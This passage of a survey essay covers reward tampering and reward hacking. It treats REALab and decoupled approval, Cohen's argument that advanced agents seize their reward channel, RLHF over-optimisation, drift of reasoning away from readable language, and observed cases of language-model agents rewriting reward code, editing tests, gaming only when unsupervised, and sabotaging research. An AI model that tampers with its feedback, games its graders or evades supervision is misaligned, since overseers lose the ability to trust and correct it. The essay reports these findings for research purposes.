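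Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, goes further and calls the solution unworkable outside known environments, because the designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. He also thinks tampering with the reward function is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent given its reward function directly need not model that function as something it could change. His first objection overstates what Everitt and colleagues require, since they allow a learned model, though someone still has to interpret it. His second objection has some force, and it suggests that current-function optimisation does not address the harder half of reward tampering.

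Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward. Their diagrams describe what an agent would gain by optimising a given objective, but a training algorithm may produce an agent that does something else.

### An experiment with movable rewards

In most simulated environments, the learner receives its reward through a part of the program that its actions cannot affect. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world without such a protected channel. The supervising program stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads the reward from their positions. The agent can also pick up the blocks. Moving one falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

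The main task is to collect apples. Small apples give a reward of 1, and a large one behind a locked door gives 10 and ends the episode. A standard learner ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a remedy in this world. It replaces rewards with approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The learner then only has to choose the best-rated action at each step, so it has no reason to work towards a later opportunity to tamper. An approval learner may still tamper when a single action is enough, and decoupling is meant to prevent that. The algorithm repeats four steps:

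1. In state $s$, draw an action $a$ from the current policy and, independently, a second action $k$ from the same policy.
2. Carry out $a$, but ask the supervisor to rate $k$.
3. Read the rating $\tilde d$ from the channel, which $a$ may have corrupted.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters by $\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely if the rating is high. Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning.

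Suppose that the supervisor's honest rating is $\delta(s,k)$ and that tampering adds some amount $c$ to the reading, whatever the question was. Because the learner draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average adjustment splits into two parts:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]$$

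The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. On average, the learner therefore changes exactly as it would with an uncorrupted channel.

Take the earlier example of a channel that correctly reports 0.6 for action A but reports 0.9 instead of 0.2 for action B. Suppose that B adds the same 0.7 to every reading, whatever the question. The readings are then:

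| Action taken | Reading when the question is about A | Reading when the question is about B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Average, if the learner takes each half the time | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A standard learner requests feedback only on the action it has just taken, so it settles on B as before. The decoupled learner compares the averages and prefers A by 0.4, the true difference. A constant offset caused endless drift in the scalar control example, but it cancels here because the learner only compares actions.

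### Where decoupling stops working

The proof requires tampering to affect all questions equally, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge is too strong for many real settings. They call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises only its own ratings, as a model would do by persuading its users of the merits of persuasion.

Suppose that B adds 0.7 only when the question is about B, and that the learner takes B with probability $p$. Questions about A then give 0.6, and questions about B give $0.2 + 0.7p$ on average. The learner still prefers A if $p$ is below about 57%. Above that, each increase in $p$ raises B's apparent rating, and the learner moves towards B permanently. If B adds 4 instead of 0.7, the threshold falls to 10%.

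Decoupling turns a learner that always moves towards tampering into one that is safe from some starting points. Many results in adaptive control similarly prove stability only inside a region whose size depends on quantities the designer may not know. Uesato and colleagues suspected that something like this might hold when self-aggrandising actions are rare, but left the proof to future work.

### What the experiments found

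Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These are the main results for the apple task:

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
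| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The decoupled policy-gradient learner tampered no more than the learner with a secure reward, which had nothing to gain from tampering and disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Most of the improvement came from approval, which alone cut the rate from 78% to 18% or 26%. An approval learner mostly gathered apples, but it picked up a block when its route passed next to one.

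Uesato and colleagues trained their detector on examples of tampering, and it missed no tampering in new examples from a standard learner. They then used it to penalise a new learner and to end any episode in which it detected tampering. The new learner eventually evaded it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A designer who checked the detector only early in training would have thought it worked.

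The experiments also show why it is risky to infer behaviour from the feedback alone. The Q-learning version needs a correction for how often it queries each action. Without that correction, the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same.

The supervisor in these experiments was close to ideal, a neural network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards and so could judge which actions would lead to high reward. Human supervisors would have to foresee the long-term consequences of actions that the agent never takes. Cohen argues that an agent trained on such ratings does roughly what a person would consider most promising, and is therefore no more capable than one that imitates people. That may be too pessimistic, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised. But the safety of approval depends on the supervisor's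 foresight, which offers less protection as the agent becomes more capable than its supervisor.

### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

AIXI uses a delusion box if it believes one exists. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to expect similar behavior from any sufficiently advanced agent that has to learn what its reward depends on.

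A cleaning robot might get its reward from a camera that checks the floor. Its experience would fit both the task hypothesis, that reward comes from clean floors, and the signal hypothesis, that reward comes from whatever number the camera system sends. Both predict the same rewards as long as the camera works. No observation can refute the signal hypothesis, because the robot learns about its reward only through the signal.

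The robot can test the two hypotheses by holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera. Suppose honest cleaning earns a reward of 0.8 per step, full control of the signal would earn 1, and the robot gives the signal hypothesis a probability of only 1%. The robot loses at most one step's cleaning reward by running the test. If the signal hypothesis is right, it gains an extra 0.2 in every later step. The test is worth running if the robot plans more than about 400 steps ahead, and the robot will then discover that the picture works.

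In his essay, Cohen defends the six assumptions behind the argument:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the signal hypothesis.
- A test that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and is cheap according to both.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably bring it about.
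- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would test its reward channel. The last two imply that it could take control of the channel and keep it, even if people tried to switch the agent off or repair the sensor. Cohen expects this to end in human extinction. He estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 39% or more, but he reached that figure by adding up his own judgements about laws, governments and developers, so it is much less secure than the argument about the two hypotheses.

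Designers can deliberately break some of the assumptions. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead would not find the test worthwhile, and one that stops learning cannot use the result. An agent that stays close to human behaviour may never try it. Cohen also grants that an agent that has seen only chessboards would probably strongly favour the simpler idea that reward comes from winning at chess. He does not expect this bias to protect agents that work in the real world, because their models already have to include cameras and computers.

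### The objection that reward is not the goal

A premise of the argument is that the agent tries to get reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that this premise misdescribes what reward does in training. In policy-gradient methods, the reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the behaviour that led to the reward, and the agent need not want the reward or even represent it.

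Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever computations the robot was running at the time, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that pressing the button itself would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to collect less rubbish. Since it cares about rubbish by now, it leaves the button alone. Turner compares this to a person who avoids addictive drugs.

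He also answers two familiar arguments that training produces agents that pursue reward. The first is that some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. The proofs require the agent to explore everything, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects agents that get a high reward. But it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about that.

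Turner agrees that AIXI would tamper with its reward, so his objection does not refute Ring and Orseau. He doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI. He later limited the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model.

The apple experiments support part of Turner's account. An agent that never has the chance to tamper is never reinforced for it, and Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what the button does. But when the blocks were within reach, the agent learned to tamper by trial and error alone. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The standard learner that left the apples for the blocks behaved that way in its small environment, although it used Q-learning rather than a policy gradient.

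Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without pursuing reward. For example, an agent might have to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It has to work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. Cohen sees no reason why an agent trained to use this strategy would not consider it elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison with people, because many human desires are innate rather than products of reinforcement.

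The video-game example shows that a capable agent must be able to reason about the source of its reward, but not that it will act on that reasoning whenever it can. A commenter on Cohen's essay describes a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about.

How much protection this offers depends on how the agent learns. *Two notions of a goal* points out that some agents stop learning once their training ends, while others go on learning as they act. An agent that has stopped learning can keep whatever goals it acquired in training, but in one that is still learning, a single successful act of tampering can reinforce itself, whatever the agent cared about before. Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it, so thoughts about reward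 can be reinforced from the start of that training. Turner noted that he had not yet analysed their case.

An agent that does not care about reward may still want to control it. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks the robot would probably want to take over the button to keep others from changing its values. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking, but the trainer loses control of the feedback channel either way. The grid-world agent that walked around the user to protect its faulty reward function had the same motive.

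## Drift and collapse when language models are trained by reward, from 2022

The adaptive controllers of the 1980s drifted and burst even though they could not model a sensor or tamper with one. Language models trained by reward also fail in ways that nobody attributes to tampering, and some of these failures look much like those of the controllers. The papers that describe them do not discuss adaptive control, so each resemblance needs checking.

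### A reward model and a policy, trained in turn

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involves two models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to their choices. Usually they assume that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$p(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

so a response that scores 1 higher wins 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model, which is the policy, to write responses with high scores. They can stop there, or collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat both steps. The reward model is the sensor in this loop, and its designers calibrated it on the responses of an earlier policy.

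Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the policy moves away from those responses. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

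They measured how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

With $d$ for its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The score rises until $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls, although the proxy's own score keeps improving. This is over-optimisation. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their peak came later.

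As with a faulty sensor in a control loop, the measurement improves while the real result gets worse. Over-optimisation differs from parameter drift because the measured score itself drives the policy the wrong way. The error in that score depends on which responses the policy writes, and training selects the responses whose scores are most inflated, so the error can't be treated as an outside disturbance with a fixed limit.

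A closer parallel is fitting a model under one controller and then using it to design a very different one. Engineers addressed that problem by changing the controller in small steps and refitting the model after each. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of the same approach on RLHF. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and distances add up across rounds, splitting the training into $k$ rounds with a fresh reward model each time adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final score. This doesn't reduce the errors already reflected in $a$, such as random noise in the proxy.

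A control engineer could work out how large a step was safe from measurements of the present loop. The nearest equivalent for RLHF comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developers have $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move a KL distance of at most $K$, then the average improvement is at most

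$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, moving further than about 7.6 cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data moves that point to 9.9 and raises the ceiling by only 14%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Developers can use the formula to find when further optimisation stops being worthwhile, but unlike the control engineer's condition, it does not guarantee that a shorter step is safe.

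### The KL penalty and leakage

Developers usually discourage the policy from moving too far by subtracting a penalty from its reward $U$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\beta}$. Suppose there are two responses that start out equally likely, and one deserves a reward of 1 and the other 0. Even if the reward is perfectly accurate, the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$ gives the worse response 12% of the time.

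Leakage had the same side effect, an error that remains even when there is no disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov had already equated leakage with regularization in machine learning, and the KL penalty is one kind of regularization. It most resembles the variant of leakage that pulls the parameters towards the designer's best guess, and both depend on how good the guess is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that the penalty can make up for a flawed reward if the reference policy is good enough, but that in many tasks no such policy exists.

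Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty did not make optimisation any safer. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Leakage keeps the state and parameters bounded under any bounded disturbance, whereas the KL penalty limits changes in probability, and a tiny change in probability can have a huge effect on the average reward if some errors are extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero without necessarily being more useful than the starting model.

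For example, suppose that under the starting policy the error in the score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy produces such responses with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

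If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0024 could raise their average by at most 0.07.

Neither leakage nor the KL penalty protects against unlimited disturbances. But training makes a response more frequent if its score is too high, whereas a disturbance such as a gust of wind does not become more frequent when it benefits the controller.

Real reward models do not seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They did not search exhaustively, and the models are small by current standards.

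This leaves over-optimisation unexplained, because they also proved that weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They attribute over-optimisation to errors that are not independent. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and errors are large only for responses whose quality is between $-1$ and 1. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting more strongly for high scores cannot push the typical quality above 1.

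Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, answer the theorem by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which gives much more weight to large increases in probability. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For the three policies in the table it is 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7, so it rises as the KL divergence vanishes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error $X$ under the new policy satisfies

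$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X^2]\;e^{D_2}}$$

which is finite whenever $D_2$ is limited and the errors have a finite variance at the start. In experiments with artificially heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that proxy and gold rewards agreed better under Rényi penalties than under the KL penalty.

The chi-squared divergence, which equals $e^{D_2} - 1$, had already given similar results. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds it to the KL penalty, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that it often prevented reward hacking better than KL in five simulated environments. A drawback of the stronger penalties is that an excellent answer the starting model would write once in a billion attempts incurs the same penalty as a worthless one that is equally rare.

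Others change the reward instead. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) sets the reward to the probability that a response beats a reference response, so it cannot exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe but can mislead an agent whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, such as a stock trader. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar responses, which made the KL penalty unnecessary. With an ordinary reward model, dropping the penalty made the policy much worse.

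This pessimism is the opposite of Campi and Kumar's remedy. Their controller could safely be optimistic because its real costs corrected any excess optimism, but a policy trained against a fixed reward model never gets such a correction.

### Language drift

Many developers now train reasoning models with verifiable rewards: a program checks the final answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The reasoning that the model writes before the answer receives no score of its own. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked whether this reasoning can move away from human language. They define the language drift of a policy as

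$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $P_{\text{human}}$ describes the reasoning and answers that people would write.

Their first theorem is that training can produce any amount of language drift even if the expected reward never falls. Suppose that a model can reason in plain English or in a private shorthand, that both lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and that people would write plain English in 99% of cases. The model's expected reward is 0.9 however often it uses each. If it uses English half the time, the drift is 0.64. If it uses English once in a million times, the drift is 13.6, and the drift grows without limit as English becomes rarer.

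Every mixture of English and shorthand gives the same reward, just as every gain setting along a line gave the same steady output in the Rohrs example. This is the geometry of parameter drift, though Sullivan and Koller do not make the comparison.

The second theorem gives a finite bound on drift under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples, including their reasoning. If 95% of the examples are in English and the model starts with an even mixture of English and shorthand, any move towards shorthand raises the training loss. In general, let $L_0$ be the loss at the start and let $\rho$ be the largest factor by which any text is more common in human language than in the training data. If the loss never rises, the drift cannot exceed $\rho L_0$. This bound can be enormous, because $\rho$ is large whenever the data leave out something that people commonly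 write.

The parallel with parameter drift is incomplete. In the control examples, a disturbance pushed the parameters in the unconstrained direction. The first theorem shows that nothing prevents such movement, but it does not identify a cause. Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model, and they suggest that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour on tasks the model could not already do.

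To test this, they trained three small models on school mathematics problems, with five runs per method. Other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer that the writer would give. The last two columns show how much easier or harder the reward-trained models' reasoning was to follow than the supervised models', with negative numbers meaning harder:

| Model | Accuracy before | After reward training | After supervised training | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to other runs of the same kind |
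|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | $-0.24$ | $-0.17$ |
| Gemma, 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | $-0.17$ | $-0.09$ |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | $+0.02$ | $+0.56$ |

The first column counts an answer as right even if the untrained model went on to write more questions. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its training was learning to stop after the answer. Its reasoning stayed legible. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for models given the same reward training from a different random seed, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction.

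The results fit the hypothesis, but the contrast depends on one model and one set of problems. Part of the gap may also come from supervised training on tidy human solutions, which could make the supervised models unusually easy to read. Qwen's supervised runs had the same advantage but showed no such gap, which counts against this explanation.

Under a third theorem, any limit on language drift also limits the achievable reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may have to choose between capable models and readable reasoning. The theorem supports this less strongly than it seems to. People sometimes make mistakes, so a model that never made any would have infinite drift by definition, even if its reasoning were perfect English. If people get a sum wrong 1% of the time and the model only once in a million times, the drift is 0.08, which is too small to make the model's reasoning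 hard to read.

The paper replies that, on problems people cannot solve, a model that kept human-style reasoning but reached correct answers would have to use the words in a new sense. That is possible, but the paper leaves the third theorem untested. The best practical evidence it cites is from DeepSeek, whose developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable and the model slightly less capable.

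Parameter drift eventually made the control loop fail, whereas language drift can happen without lowering the reward. It makes the reasoning harder to follow for the people and programs that read it to check what the model is doing. Scoring the reasoning for legibility would supply the missing information, much as a richer command does for an adaptive controller, but it would also make the legibility checker part of the feedback channel.

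### Collapse in online preference training

In online RLHF, developers update the reward model and the policy after every small batch of comparisons. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way at Google DeepMind, using batches of 64 prompts and a larger model in place of human raters. They report that earlier online algorithms "tank", meaning that performance improves for some number of batches and then collapses.

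One could return to a version from before the collapse, or delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate. Either choice meant lower performance. Slower adaptation had similarly only delayed many of the failures in adaptive control.

The remedy was a small change to the update rule. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the policy update was

$$\left(p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)$$

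minus the gradient of a KL penalty. The new part is the small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge. With it, the collapse did not occur.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain why this works, but the formula suggests a reason. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model prefers $y$ with probability 0.7, the two responses get signals of $+0.2$ and $-0.2$. A change that makes both responses equally less likely has no net effect on the objective, so the objective does not prevent it, and the lost probability can go to text that nobody has compared. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the signals become $+0.25$ and $-0.15$, and the same change makes the objective worse.

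If the responses were random draws from exactly the policy being trained, the nudge would cancel out on average, as tampering did in decoupled approval. Here the nudge may not cancel, because the algorithm samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step and picks some pairs by their scores. If this explanation is right, the collapse is a case of drift, and the nudge resembles leakage in being a small constant correction in a direction that the original signal does not constrain. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone measures where the probability goes.

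The KL penalty in this algorithm pulls the policy towards a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters, not towards the starting model, so it could not have stopped a slow drift. If each update keeps 99% of the old average, the average trails a steadily moving policy by 99 steps, however far the policy has moved from the starting model. In an adaptive controller, leakage towards such an average would slow parameter drift but would not bound the parameters.

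The collapse is sudden, like bursting. But a burst corrects itself, and the paper describes no such recovery, even though the reward model keeps learning from new comparisons.

Online training also has a problem found in closed-loop control, which is that the learner gets data only about what it currently does. The paper's most efficient algorithm addresses this with a form of probing, collecting comparisons for the pairs on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

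Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can stay trapped even when its estimates of its present returns are exact. In their simplest example, a small network fitted to action S earns 0 from S and would earn $-0.5$ from action E, so it keeps choosing S. If the same network were refitted to E, it would earn 0.5. Their remedy is to keep enough old data about the neglected action in the training mix. They tested it in games and simulated control tasks, not in language models.

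### A controller for drift

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, built a feedback controller into the training itself. Their reward model scores responses along three dimensions, which correspond roughly to helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A policy that exploits one of them, for example by writing ever longer answers, should make the responses vary mostly along that dimension. The controller therefore tracks each dimension's share $s_l$ of the total variance and compares it with the share at the start:

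$$D(t) = \sum_{l=1}^{3} s_l(t)\,\ln\frac{s_l(t)}{s_l(0)}$$

While $D$ exceeds 0.2, the controller multiplies the weight of each dimension by $\sqrt{s_l(0)/s_l(t)}$, rescales the weights to average 1, and increases the KL coefficient by half, up to a maximum. If the shares start equal and shift to 80%, 10% and 10%, $D$ is 0.46, and one correction cuts the first dimension's weight to 0.45 and raises the others to 1.27. Once $D$ falls below 0.2, the settings gradually return to normal.

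They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five epochs, or passes through the data, with reward models of two sizes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as the judge:

| Reward model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
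| 2B | On | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| 8B | Off | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8B | On | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

Without the controller, performance peaked in the second epoch and then fell by 8 to 9 points, whereas the controlled runs stayed within a point of their peak. The difference by the fifth epoch is too large to dismiss, but its cause is less clear. After three epochs the uncontrolled runs had a $D$ of only 0.18 and 0.11, below the level at which the controller acts, yet the controlled runs were already about 4 points ahead. Brief spikes above that level might explain the early lead, as might differences between runs, since the paper gives no error bars and the larger model did 2 points better without the controller in the second epoch.

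With the threshold at 0.05, the controller opposed legitimate changes, and the result after three epochs was slightly worse than with no controller. At 0.4 it intervened later and scored about a point lower than at the default. The design most resembles the form of leakage that acts only when the parameters exceed a chosen size, although Umer and colleagues do not draw that comparison. They describe their method as a closed-loop controller, and acknowledge that they have not proved it converges and that poor settings could make it oscillate. The theorems for leakage do not supply the missing proof, because they assume a plant of known form and a correctly measured error.

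The controller also relies on the reward model that the policy is exploiting. It can detect that one dimension has outgrown the others, but not that the scores are wrong. If a policy exploited all three dimensions equally, their shares would stay the same and $D$ would remain at zero.

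## Tampering observed in AI agents, from 2024

Since 2024, researchers have caught language-model agents changing the tests used to grade them and even their own reward code. These agents now often work in the same files as the tests. Over-optimisation and language drift, by contrast, can occur without an agent altering its own feedback.

Such tampering may be a habit that training reinforced after a chance success, or a deliberate choice by an agent that models its feedback channel. The behaviour can look identical in both cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It could do so without any notion of a grader.

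Whether an agent tampers out of habit or by choice matters because a habit should stay close to the situations that produced it, whereas an agent that understands its feedback may tamper with a feedback channel it has never encountered. Tampering that carries over to a new channel therefore suggests a choice. So does tampering that appears before any tampering has been rewarded, since a habit needs an earlier reward. The agent's written reasoning may also help distinguish the two, although a model can act on beliefs it never writes down.

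### From gaming tasks to rewriting the reward

In a 2024 experiment by Denison and co-authors, some language models rewrote their own reward function, although they had never been rewarded for doing so. Their earlier training tasks had rewarded simpler tricks, and a general lesson from those tasks, such as looking for the easiest route to a high score, could have been enough to lead them to tamper.

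According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, standard mitigations did not eliminate the tampering. Højmark and colleagues suggest this is because a well-behaved model and one that pursues reward can act identically while being graded, so training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training as evidence that models that learn to hack may go on to sabotage research. Sabotage does not obviously earn a higher score, so neither a narrow habit of cheating nor the pursuit of reward explains it well. Learning to cheat may have changed the models' behaviour more broadly.

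A model that can find new exploits may not be inclined to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models that were fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

### The gridworlds revisited

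In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published a set of small grid worlds for testing the safety of learning agents. Each agent receives an observed reward, and a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and gave them to language models.

One of the worlds, Tomato Watering, tests for tampering. The agent should water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. These are the average scores of four models that had no training on the task:

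| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Three of the four models received more reward than they had earned, without having trained in this world. They may not have understood what they were doing, so what looks like deliberate tampering may not have been. The prompt did not explain the goal, and a model could easily mistake a bucket for a watering tool. The highest possible observed reward was about 55, and an agent that understood the trick should have come closer to it.

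Another of the worlds shows that the scores can be misleading. It contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not avoid that tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score only because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They did not train any on Tomato Watering, but models trained in two other worlds did form habits. In a version of the boat race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models showed no such gap before training. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past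 moves and a bonus for varied output all failed to break the habit. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* likewise reports that models learned to exploit four flawed training scenarios without being told to cheat.

In the other world, a short cut crosses a square that carries a penalty, but the observed reward includes the penalty only if a supervisor is present. An agent that models its feedback channel would take the short cut only when unsupervised. The four untrained models took it whether or not the supervisor was present. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. It is unlikely to have reached 40 if it often crossed the square under supervision, so it had probably learned to cross only when the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao do not draw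 this conclusion, and their maximum is an estimate.

If it is right, it also shows that behaviour that depends on supervision does not prove that the agent understands what the supervisor does. A dog, for example, can learn by trial and error to stay off the sofa while its owner is in the room.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change the model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while some other authority wants ordinary loops. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. The measure is

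$$\text{grader gap} = p_1 - p_2$$

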